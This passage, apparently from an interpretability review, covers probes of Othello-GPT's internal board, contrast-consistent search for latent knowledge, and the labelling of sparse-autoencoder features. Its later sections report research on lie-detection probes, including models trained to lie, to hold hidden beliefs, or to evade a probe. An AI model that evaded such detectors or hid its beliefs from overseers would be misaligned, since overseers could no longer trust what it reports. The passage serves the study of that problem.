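where B is a matrix that the probe computes from the activations by a linear map. This probe also reached 99% accuracy, with 58% as many parameters as the separate linear probes. A generic compression of the linear probes to the same size reached only 85%. Neighbouring squares tended to have similar vectors, much more so than in control experiments that replaced the model's activations with random codes for the same boards.

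Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that linear directions may be projections of a more structured representation, though they don't claim that the model itself builds its board out of separate vectors for squares and states. If the directions are projections, a list of them is an incomplete description of how the model represents the board. Nanda's result would still hold, because edits along the linear directions worked almost perfectly in their experiments, even for several squares at once.

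The hypothesis also combines two claims that *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes: that a model represents features linearly, and that later computation can access them linearly. The first can be true without the second, because a layer could add a direction to the residual stream for every property but crowd the directions so tightly that only a non-linear method could separate them. Othello-GPT seems to satisfy both conditions for its board. The neuron that Nanda found in layer 5 has input weights that match the directions for "C0 is blank", "D1 is theirs" and "E2 is mine", so it can read all three with a weighted sum.

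The hypothesis has become a common working assumption, though researchers have examined few other models as closely as Othello-GPT. In their survey, Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers use the hypothesis to justify linear probes, sparse autoencoders or edits that add a direction to the activations. The best-known mathematical arguments for it apply only to a model's last layer, but the edits to Othello-GPT worked best in its middle layers.

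## Whether a readable board amounts to a world model

The linear probes and edits showed that Othello-GPT's activations contain the board and that the model uses it to choose moves. They did not show how the model works out the board from a list of moves. A programmer would write one short procedure that works for every square. It would look in all eight directions from the new disc and flip any line of the opponent's discs that ends in one of the player's own. But a network could also get the board right with thousands of separate rules, each for a few squares.

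In July 2024, four researchers in a training programme under Nanda argued on LessWrong that Othello-GPT had probably learned "just a bag of independent heuristics". They called the post an interim report, but it has become a standard reference in the argument over whether such a network has a *world model*, a term with several competing definitions.

### A rule for four squares

The post's most detailed example is L1N421, neuron 421 in layer 1. It is active when the last move was A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, and it pushes the internal board towards "theirs" on B4, C4 and D4. This is correct if the opponent has just trapped the discs on B4 and C4 between A4 and D4. A neuron in layer 0 inhibits L1N421 if B4 is empty. Three attention heads supply that neuron with input that depends on whether B4 appears earlier in the list of moves.

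The rule ignores who owns the discs, so it is sometimes wrong. Suppose the player to move owns B4, C4 and D4, and E4 is empty. The opponent's move to A4 flips nothing along this line, but L1N421 still pushes all three squares towards "theirs". When the rule is wrong, the model takes more layers to arrive at the right board. The rule also doesn't carry over to other parts of the board.

The model's estimate for a square often rises and falls several times between layers 0 and 4, as one would expect if many fallible rules each contributed a little. For empty squares, though, the same team found a more uniform mechanism, in which one head in layer 0 marks the square of the previous move as occupied and another does the same for the move before that. The team suspected that other heads handle older moves but didn't check.

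### Neurons that match board patterns

The post also studied how the model gets from the board to the legal moves. A pattern is a line of discs that makes a particular move legal, and there are 1,036 patterns, with 15 to 18 for each square. The post treated each MLP neuron as a detector that is on when its activation exceeds a threshold, and compared the neurons with the patterns in 60,000 positions.

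They measured the match with the *F1 score*. Precision is the share of the positions with the neuron on that contain the pattern, and recall is the share of the positions with the pattern in which the neuron is on. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If 1,000 of 60,000 positions contain a pattern, and a neuron is on in 990 of those 1,000 and in 10 others, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.99. A neuron that is on in all 60,000 has perfect recall, but its precision is 1/60 and its F1 is about 0.03.

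The model had 610 neurons that each had an F1 above 0.99 for a set of patterns that all make the same move legal. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. Counting all neurons with an F1 above 0.9 raised coverage to 90.6%.

A high F1 shows only that a neuron's activation is correlated with a pattern, so the authors also ablated the neurons. In layers 3 to 6, ablating a neuron lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5 percentage points and changed the probability of other moves by 0.03 points. The effect is specific to the neuron's move but small, since the model spreads its probability evenly over the legal moves and gives each about 10% when there are ten. It may be small because several neurons detect the same pattern and compensate when one is ablated. In layer 7, ablation raised the move's probability by an average of 15 points. The authors suggest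 that neurons in this last layer lower the probability of individual moves to keep the distribution even.

Some neurons respond to the number of moves played, whatever those moves were. This could serve as a shortcut, since edge and corner squares are more often legal late in the game. The authors hadn't worked out what the model uses these neurons for.

### What eight layers can compute

One commenter doubted that a transformer of this shape could do much better than local rules. At any layer, attention can read only what earlier layers have computed at earlier positions. If the board after move 20 is complete only after layer 5, the model can't use it for move 21 until layer 6, and by then the board after move 21 should be complete too.

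Othello-GPT cannot update the board one move at a time, as a programmer would, because that can take up to 60 steps and the network has eight layers. The steps must run in order, since which discs a move flips depends on who owned them before, and so on all the earlier flips. The network therefore has to work from partly computed boards, and rules that are usually right are one way to obtain them. The commenter also wasn't sure that a rule for all positions would be any simpler, because the network would still have to repeat the check for every square. Another participant, who had looked for the best algorithm within these limits, thought Othello-GPT might already be close to it.

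An experiment with a model trained on a smaller, 6×6 Othello board fits this argument. Its author calculated that updating the board move by move would take 31 layers, but probes could read the board after about five.

Another commenter questioned the contrast between heuristics and algorithms. An electronic adder is made of simple logical operations, none of which looks like addition. In complexity theory, a family of such circuits counts as one algorithm if a single program can generate the circuit for every input size. By analogy, Othello-GPT's rules might amount to an algorithm if a short description could generate them all.

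This weakens the evidence from the pattern neurons. The 1,036 patterns have a short description, and a network that checked them all in parallel would need detectors much like the ones the authors found. L1N421 is better evidence for a bag of heuristics, because its rule gives wrong answers and doesn't carry over to other squares, but it is only one of more than 16,000 neurons. The authors said they couldn't rule out a compact algorithm alongside the rules. They also worried that the model was much too large for its task, which would let it memorize rules where a smaller network might have to learn something more general.

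### Later tests of the rules

Two of the post's authors later helped automate the search for rules. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board, the last move and the discs that move flipped. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activation.

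Replacing these rule-like neurons with their trees' predictions, across several layers at once, left the model's accuracy high. Removing the neurons or setting them to their mean activations caused a sharp drop. The trees therefore capture much of what these neurons contribute to the model's accuracy.

Singh and colleagues also ran a more selective ablation than the one in the post. For each square, they chose two patterns that make it a legal move, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column, and ablated all the neurons whose trees matched one of the two. Outside the central 4×4 block, the move's probability fell by 6.2 percentage points when the targeted pattern made it legal and by 3.1 points when the other pattern did. It fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of cases with the targeted pattern and 7.9% with the other. So in most cases the model still gave the move a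 substantial probability, and the researchers concluded that they were missing other mechanisms.

Their study also strengthens the case that the model uses the board that probes read. They deleted a probe's directions from the activations after layer 5 and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than chance, so the model has no second linear copy of the board, at least at that layer.

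Other work fits the idea of readable rules less well. A later forum post found mild evidence against the view that single neurons carry such rules. Singh and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis of circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next. Their trees don't cover these circuits, which aren't rule-based. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a thesis on 6×6 Othello, looked for rules in transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to stand in for MLPs. In layer 0, 58.1% of the transcoder features matched a readable rule with an F1 above 0.99, but in layer 5 only 1.8% did. In the 8×8 model, however, Singh and colleagues found the most rule-like neurons in layers 5 and 6. The thesis attributes the unexplained features mainly to a shortage of suitable descriptions of the game, so better descriptions might reveal more rules.

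The model's errors are also a clue, because a correct general procedure would make none. Garg found that the released model's top prediction was legal in 99.94% of positions, but in only 98.67% of positions after a pass, which the list of moves doesn't mark. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves grows during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Local rules that fail in rare positions would produce errors like these, but a general procedure that the network carries out imprecisely might too, with mistakes that accumulate as the game gets longer.

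### What counts as a world model

The 2024 post does not deny that Othello-GPT has an internal board. It describes a plan to rebuild the model by hand from its rules, and treats success as further evidence for the board. No one in this dispute thinks the model has simply memorized games. The philosophical paper *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a sceptical view of language models as real-world versions of Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every reply in an enormous table. A bag of heuristics is more than a table, because its rules combine to give the right board in games the model has never seen.

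People who say that Othello-GPT has a world model need a definition based on what the network represents. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer one. All three had worked on the original Othello paper. Let w be the state of the world, α(w) the input it produces and f(α(w)) the resulting activations. The network contains a world model if there are simple functions g and φ such that

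g(f(α(w))) = φ(w).

In Othello, α(w) is the list of moves, φ(w) is the current board and g is a linear probe. The definition excludes trivial cases by requiring that no equally simple function can recover the board from the input or the output. The model is causal only if the output also depends on it.

Othello-GPT plausibly meets the definition. Garg showed that a record of who placed each disc predicts the board much less accurately than the linear probe does. Different boards can have the same legal moves, so the output doesn't determine the board. Editing the model's representation of the board also changes the output. The definition doesn't require a compact procedure or an ability to simulate future moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give Othello-GPT as an example of a network that has a world model and also uses brittle heuristics.

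In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that the 2022 paper had not impressed her, because a non-linear probe might compute the board itself. The linear result changed her mind, and she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove it. She accepts that the internal board is causal and relevant to the task, but she also expects a world model to be abstract and easy to use. If the 2024 post is right, she doubts that Othello-GPT's board qualifies.

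In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell describes a scale of solar system models proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, which runs from a look-up table through a map and an orrery to a full simulator. An orrery is a mechanical model whose moving parts show where the planets will be. She thinks Othello-GPT is closer to Ptolemy's epicycles, which gave mostly accurate predictions by using many special corrections. One sign of this, in her view, is that it couldn't easily adapt to a 10×10 board.

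Nobody can try that on the released model, because it has tokens for only 60 squares. The nearest evidence is in *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), which trained single networks on two games at once. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour, and the rule for legal moves also differs. Probes trained on ordinary Othello could edit the network's representation of the variant's board nearly as well as the variant's own probes. In another experiment, the second game had the same rules but scrambled tokens. After a rotation, the directions for the two boards had a cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions.

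The format of the internal board is abstract in the sense that it isn't tied to a particular set of rules or tokens. The experiments don't show whether the procedures that fill in the board are also abstract, which Mitchell doubts. Chawla and colleagues write that recent work has converged on the representational definition, but Mitchell's definition and at least one other require more.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) test behaviour rather than activations. If two openings lead to the same board, the model should allow the same continuations after both, and it should distinguish openings that lead to different boards. The Othello-GPT trained on random legal games did well on both tests. It also kept producing nearly perfect games when the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. A second model from the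 2022 paper, trained on championship games, did badly on both tests and failed immediately after such replacements. Probes and tests of next-move accuracy had shown little difference between the two models.

In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues set a harder test by checking whether a network uses the board when it learns something new. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned their own Othello models on small samples, and examined the labels the models predicted for other games. They scored the predictions on two measures, each with a perfect score of 1. A transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.70 on giving the same label to games that reach the same board, and an untrained one scored 0.71. The pretrained transformer scored 0.62 on distinguishing different boards, compared with 0.84 for the untrained one.

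The pretrained models tended to treat different boards with the same legal moves as identical. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models extrapolate from heuristics, and cite the 2024 post in support. This is compatible with the accurate linear probes, because a network's activations can contain the whole board while fine-tuning draws mainly on which moves are legal, the information its original training rewarded.

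## Whether a probe trained without labels finds what a model believes

Researchers who probe Othello-GPT can look up the true board for every position, but nobody has a similar record of what a language model believes. Labels written by people record what people think is true, so a probe trained on them may only learn to predict human opinion. There are also no labels for questions that people can't answer.

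*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a method for training a probe without labels. In a forum post on how the paper fits into alignment research, Burns said he hoped methods of this kind might one day recover the beliefs of systems that know more than people do. He later added that he doubted current models have beliefs in any deep sense.

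### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS starts with yes-or-no questions. The researcher turns each one into a *contrast pair*, two texts of which exactly one is true, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both texts, and the researcher records its activations at the last token of each.

The two activation vectors differ most obviously because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, CCS subtracts the average of all the "Yes" vectors from each "Yes" vector, and does the same for the "No" vectors. The resulting vectors should include information about which text is true.

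A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all pairs of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second measures confidence and is small when at least one probability is close to zero. Without the second term, a probe could get a perfect score by always answering 0.5.

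If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" for the question about cats, the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. The average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is 0.85, so the probe's answer is "yes". A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and the best constant output, 0.4, has a loss of 0.20.

If the two probabilities were swapped, the loss would still be 0.05 but the answer would be "no". A probe that is always right can therefore have the same loss as one that is always wrong. Burns and colleagues describe a possible way to determine which is which without labels, but in their evaluations they used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test set.

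### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and reading comprehension. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets. On the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, adjusted so that half were "yes", averaged 67.2%, and a supervised probe averaged 83.7%. Burns and colleagues attributed CCS's success to the logical structure of truth, which they thought few other features in a language model would share.

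Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. According to a footnote, correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the drop may just be due to the unusual prompt, even though the results look like those of a model that represents correct answers it doesn't give. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't tested CCS on models that actively lie.

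### Random probes and many directions

In March 2023 Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, posted a reanalysis of CCS on the Alignment Forum. He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, an open model trained only to predict text, and kept only datasets on which a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate. One result favoured CCS. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as separate probes for each, so CCS wasn't just exploiting quirks of individual datasets.

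Roger then tried probes with random weights and no training. They averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets, partly because the scoring rule reverses a probe's answers if it is right less than half the time. For example, if half of all random probes were right 75% of the time and the other half 25%, their average accuracy would be 50%, but reversing the worse half's answers would raise it to 75%. CCS has to beat the random probes' accuracy, not 50%, to show that its training achieves anything.

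The probe trained without labels beat random probes. Burns replied that improving accuracy from 75% to 95% cuts errors to a fifth, and he doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

Roger also tested whether CCS finds a unique direction. He trained one probe, then a second whose direction had to be at right angles to the first, and continued until he had 20. Accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, it was 92% for the first probe and 91% for the second. Roger concluded that the model has many truth-like features and that it might be hard to tell which one corresponds to its beliefs.

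Burns thought the 20 directions might all represent the same feature, because many different planes can separate two clusters of points that are far apart in a space with thousands of dimensions. He wanted to know whether the probes gave different answers, which Roger hadn't reported. The probes' accuracies limit how often they can disagree, because two probes can give different answers to a yes-or-no question only if one of them is wrong. The first two probes on UnifiedQA can disagree on at most 17% of questions. That favours Burns's reading for this model, although the questions on which they disagree could be the ones that matter.

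A more serious problem for the theory behind CCS was that its probes were often inconsistent on new questions. Their loss was sometimes above 0.20, which a probe can get by giving every text the same probability, and they often rated both texts in a pair as true or both as false. Suppose a probe gives 0.95 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No". Its loss is 1.53, but CCS averages 0.95 with 1 − 0.9 to get 0.525, which is above 0.5, so the answer is still "yes". CCS could therefore be accurate without satisfying the condition that was supposed to identify truth.

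The 2022 paper illustrated CCS with a plot of consistent probabilities, but the plot used training data. Burns agreed to label the plot properly. He argued that accuracy matters more than loss, and that researchers can add new questions to the training set because CCS needs no labels. This is a reasonable defence of CCS as a classifier. But if its probes are consistent only on the questions they were trained on, their consistency is poor evidence that they have found a belief.

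CCS also depended on the wording of the prompt. Adding "That's right!" after the answer greatly reduced its accuracy on the last layer of GPT-J. A supervised probe was unaffected, so the information was still there. CCS did better eight layers earlier, perhaps because the last layer mainly keeps what the model needs to predict the next token.

### Simpler methods on the same pairs

In May 2023 the machine learning researcher Scott Emmons argued that the contrast pairs, rather than the new loss, accounted for most of CCS's performance. The 2022 paper already contained the evidence, so he ran no new experiments. Burns and colleagues had subtracted the "No" vector from the "Yes" vector in each pair and applied *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the direction where these differences vary most. They had also searched for a direction that separates the differences into two groups.

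| Method | Labels used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | No | 62.8% |
| Model's own answers, adjusted to half "yes" | No | 67.2% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | No | 70.1% |
| Search for two groups | No | 70.2% |
| CCS | No | 71.2% |
| Supervised probe | Yes | 83.7% |

Emmons, who quoted slightly lower figures for the two simpler methods, calculated that they reach 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy. These ratios make the methods look more alike than they are, since guessing would reach 70% of CCS's accuracy. CCS improves on the models' adjusted answers by 4.0 percentage points and PCA by 2.9, nearly three-quarters as much. Emmons suspected that the remaining gap came from a constant that CCS can adjust and the other methods can't, but he didn't test this.

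His post also includes a calculation by Nora Belrose, another researcher, which shows that PCA and CCS are closer in principle than they seem. Let x and y be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. Both average zero after normalisation, so

Var(x − y) = E[x²] + E[y²] − 2E[xy].

PCA chooses the direction that maximizes this expression. The first two terms favor extreme scores, much like the confidence term in CCS, and the last favors scores with opposite signs, much like the consistency term. PCA's success therefore shows that the CCS loss is unnecessary, but not that consistency is irrelevant.

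### Why any property can satisfy the loss

The most thorough critique came from Google DeepMind in December 2023. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss isn't specific to truth or knowledge. Take any yes-or-no property of the questions, for example whether a question mentions an animal. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and set

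p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h.

The two probabilities add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the probe has the lowest possible loss, zero. Its answer is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h, so it detects animals.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that CCS will learn them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added distractors to the prompts to see what CCS would find. Their main model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. They trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points.

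One experiment added "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. CCS, PCA and a standard clustering method had all been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones with ordinary prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50% with the extra words. PCA and clustering instead separated the reviews by the added word, as did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly.

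A forum commenter asked how CCS could have learned to rely on the extra word, since both texts in a pair contain it. A probe that detected only "Banana" would give both texts the same probability, so its loss would be high. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, explained that the probe learns a combination of the extra word and the answer.

| Extra word | Answer | Plain "Banana" detector | Detector that flips with the answer |
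|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Positive | 1 | 1 |
| Banana | Negative | 1 | 0 |
| Shed | Positive | 0 | 0 |
| Shed | Negative | 0 | 1 |

The plain detector has a loss of 2 on "Banana" pairs and 1 on "Shed" pairs, while the detector that flips its output with the answer has a loss of 0 on both. Normalisation removes the direction for the answer but not a separate direction for the combination of word and answer. More normalisation wouldn't be an easy fix, because CCS is supposed to find the same kind of combination, since whether "It is positive" is true depends on both the review and the answer.

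The colour of a disc in Othello was also a combination of two properties, and linear probes failed to read it because Othello-GPT had no direction for it. Shah's explanation holds only if Chinchilla has a direction even for a combination as odd as this one. The commenter thought it would be shocking if language models generally had such directions and ran experiments to prove Shah wrong, but reported in January 2024 that Shah was right.

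A real dataset is unlikely to contain anything as conspicuous as "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues also tested the effect of a character's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and stated whether she thought the review was positive. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A supervised probe still worked well in all the experiments, so the model still encoded the correct answer. The unsupervised probes may not have found a representation of what Alice believes. According to a footnote, they might only have detected whether the word for her opinion matched the answer at the end.

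In a subtler version, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, and the prompt didn't state her opinion on the final question. Almost half of the CCS probes matched her answers about companies, although they did well on other topics. CCS did worse here than two simpler methods, PCA and clustering, which mostly gave the right answers.

These experiments show that the CCS loss can't rule out features other than truth, but they don't show that CCS found such a feature in 2022, when nobody had planted a distractor. The prompt affected results even without a distractor. On questions about common misconceptions, the methods were more accurate on Chinchilla when the prompt included instructions to interpret each question literally. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions shouldn't matter if the methods are detecting what the model knows.

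In a forum post about their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues gave a probability of over 95% that CCS won't directly help with alignment, and 70% that the wider class of consistency-based methods won't. They expect a capable model to represent the beliefs of many other people and characters, which could be just as consistent as its own. They still disagreed with Burns and colleagues about whether there was any evidence that the features CCS had recovered included the model's own knowledge.

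Their evidence for this broader argument was weaker than their proof. They had tried to show CCS picking up the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, but the probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy. They blamed several possible faults in the experiment, and most of the team remained 90 to 95% confident in the hypothesis. Farquhar and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that CCS sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe finds truth.

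### Later tests of label-free probes

All the training sets in the 2022 paper had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a forum post from August 2023, reported that CCS can fail without this balance. A researcher who uses CCS without labels can't check whether the data is balanced.

Researchers continued to use CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to remove distractors by grouping similar contrast pairs and normalising each group separately. Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, including Roger, published *CCS-Lib* (2025), a software package for the method.

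Roger also co-wrote the most extensive recent test, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared CCS, PCA, random probes and several prompting methods on Llama 3.1 models. It also tested whether a probe trained with labels on an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, would work on harder tasks.

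The first test had the methods judge solutions to school maths problems. Adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the tense changed it by less than 2. This fits DeepMind's conclusion that such methods pick up whichever feature is most prominent. On a set of political statements, nearly all the methods tracked political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy.

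The effect of imbalance was less consistent. CCS did worse when every solution in the training set was correct, but about as well as usual, or better, when every solution was wrong. In a more realistic task, the methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after training on data that was at least 99% safe. The score was the probability of ranking a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so chance is 0.5. Only the probe trained on comparing numbers exceeded 0.75. It scored 0.87 on the model with 70 billion parameters but 0.67 on the one with 8 billion.

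The methods were also overconfident about questions with no factual answer. According to a blog post on the same work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, one prompting method classified all politically liberal answers as correct. Canavan and colleagues tried combining many probes, and combining CCS with labelled data from the easy task. Both sometimes helped, but not reliably. They also tested the grouping method from 2024 on some of the data and didn't think it changed their conclusions.

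### Probes for lies

Many researchers instead use labelled examples to train probes that detect lies, with encouraging early results. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) found that, in models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts, linear probes on the middle layers usually recover a model's latent knowledge regardless of its output.

To label a lie, researchers need evidence of what the model takes to be true. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses data in which a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This method doesn't rely on human opinion alone, but it covers only lies that a prompt requests. The study therefore also tests its probes on types of lies absent from their training data.

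The problem with Alice also arises when a model plays a character who believes false things. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 responses collected from three models playing such characters, for example conspiracy theorists. Many probes failed, especially when they had to separate correct from incorrect answers given under the same persona. Training with labels didn't solve the problem, probably because truth was correlated with other properties in the training data.

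Lies that a model has been trained to tell are harder to detect than lies it tells on instruction. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four detectors, two of them activation probes, on instructed lies from 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. All four worked better on more capable models. Cooney then tested 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, and verified those beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. Both probes did much worse on these models, as did a detector based on output probabilities. A language model that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible there. He concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

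A developer could also train a model to defeat a particular probe, deliberately or by accident. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for reading knowledge that a model won't reveal, and includes a model trained to evade that method. The paper recommends using the readout alongside other checks in an audit.

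## When an autoencoder feature counts as interpretable

To train a lie probe, researchers choose the property in advance and label examples of it. They train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without such labels and name its features afterwards, so a feature can be called "deception" although nobody trained it to detect deception. Much of the forum criticism of SAE features is about whether these names are right.

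### From the training loss to a label

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. For each activation vector x, an SAE of this kind first computes how active every feature is:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + cᵢ).

Training sets the vector eᵢ and the number cᵢ for each feature, along with its direction dᵢ. If x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x, training minimises the average of

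L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of each direction because the SAE could otherwise make every f a hundred times smaller and every d a hundred times longer, which would cut the penalty a hundredfold without changing the reconstruction. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k most active features for each vector.

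Since this loss doesn't measure meaning, naming a feature is a separate step. The simplest way to name one is to read the 20 or so texts in a large collection that activate it most strongly. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, an early forum replication, did this informally. Leaving out features that are hardly ever active, six of the first eight examined seemed interpretable.

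Nobody can read their way through the largest of Anthropic's three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, which has about 34 million features, so researchers automate the process. One language model looks at texts that activate a feature and writes a description. A language model that is given only this description then predicts where the feature is active in other texts, and the *auto-interpretability score* measures how well it does. There are several versions of the test:

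- In *simulation*, the model predicts the strength of the activation at each token, and the score is the correlation with the real values.
- In *detection*, it decides which texts activate the feature at all.
- In *fuzzing*, it sees texts with certain tokens marked and decides whether the feature is really active on those tokens.

Templeton and colleagues used simulation to compare 100 random features with 100 random neurons, and the features scored significantly higher. They also had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well the text at an activation matched the feature's description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match).

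### Only on coffee, or on all coffee

Someone who calls a feature "the coffee feature" claims both *specificity* (when the feature is active, the text is about coffee) and *sensitivity* (when the text is about coffee, the feature is active). These correspond to the precision and recall of the Othello neurons.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 sentences are about coffee. Feature A is active on 20 sentences, all of them about espresso. Its specificity is 100% and its sensitivity is 20/200, or 10%. Feature B is active on all 200 coffee sentences and, more weakly, on 300 sentences that contain words such as "coffin" and "coffer". Its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 200/500, or 40%. The top 20 examples for both features are all about coffee, as they would be for a perfect coffee feature, so someone who reads only the top examples can't tell the three apart.

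Some real features miss text that fits their label, and some activate on text that doesn't. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated some of Anthropic's experiments using Llama 3.1 8B, public SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer, and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. A layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" activates on coffee in English, German and Japanese, but not on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema". A layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" also activates on "coffin".

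Ronge and colleagues then suppressed the layer 29 feature and gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The normal model wrote about a coffin, and the altered model used words such as "casket". This is consistent with a feature for the letters "coff". Such a feature is easy to understand, so the problem is that it was mislabeled.

Another feature, labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences", was just as active on a photographer's exposure settings. The feature may combine several concepts that share a word, or it may respond only to the word "exposure" and o4-mini described it badly. Ronge and colleagues also found abstract features that behaved as labelled, including one for regret and mourning. They picked their examples by hand, so the paper shows that wrong labels exist but not how common they are.

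Wrong labels can also come from the choice of texts. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. A neuron's top sentences in one dataset often suggested a single simple concept, but its top sentences in another dataset could suggest a different one. The same happened with directions that combine many neurons, which is what SAE features are. One cause was that each dataset covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. Stephen Casper, who had published predictions about Anthropic's paper before it came out, criticized the paper for not citing this kind of work, since its method seemed open to the same illusion.

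### What forum readers found in "Scaling Monosemanticity"

Anthropic had reported some of the problem in its own paper. To test specificity, its researchers chose four features that were easy to describe, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activations of each matched the description. The strongest activations all matched well, but the match got worse as activations weakened. The bridge feature, for example, activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

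Templeton and colleagues suggested several reasons why a feature's weak activations might match its description less well. The model might use activation strength to represent confidence, or weak activations might stand for related ideas. The SAE might separate features imperfectly, or the description might be slightly wrong in a way that shows up only at low strength. They weren't very worried, because the largest activations affect the model most.

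They had more trouble measuring sensitivity, which requires a fair sample of texts about a concept. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge feature was the most active feature, on average, in every one. That is encouraging, but it tests only one feature on a handful of sentences that are very plainly about the bridge.

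Robert AIZI (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, objected to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature". He pointed out that the median activation was irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own ratings, and he estimated by eye from the published graph that the name fits less than 10% of the feature's activations. He accepted the name for very strong activations. Anthropic had also shown that forcing the feature to ten times its maximum made the model identify itself as the bridge, but that is little evidence of what the feature does at a tenth of its maximum, which is closer to its usual level.

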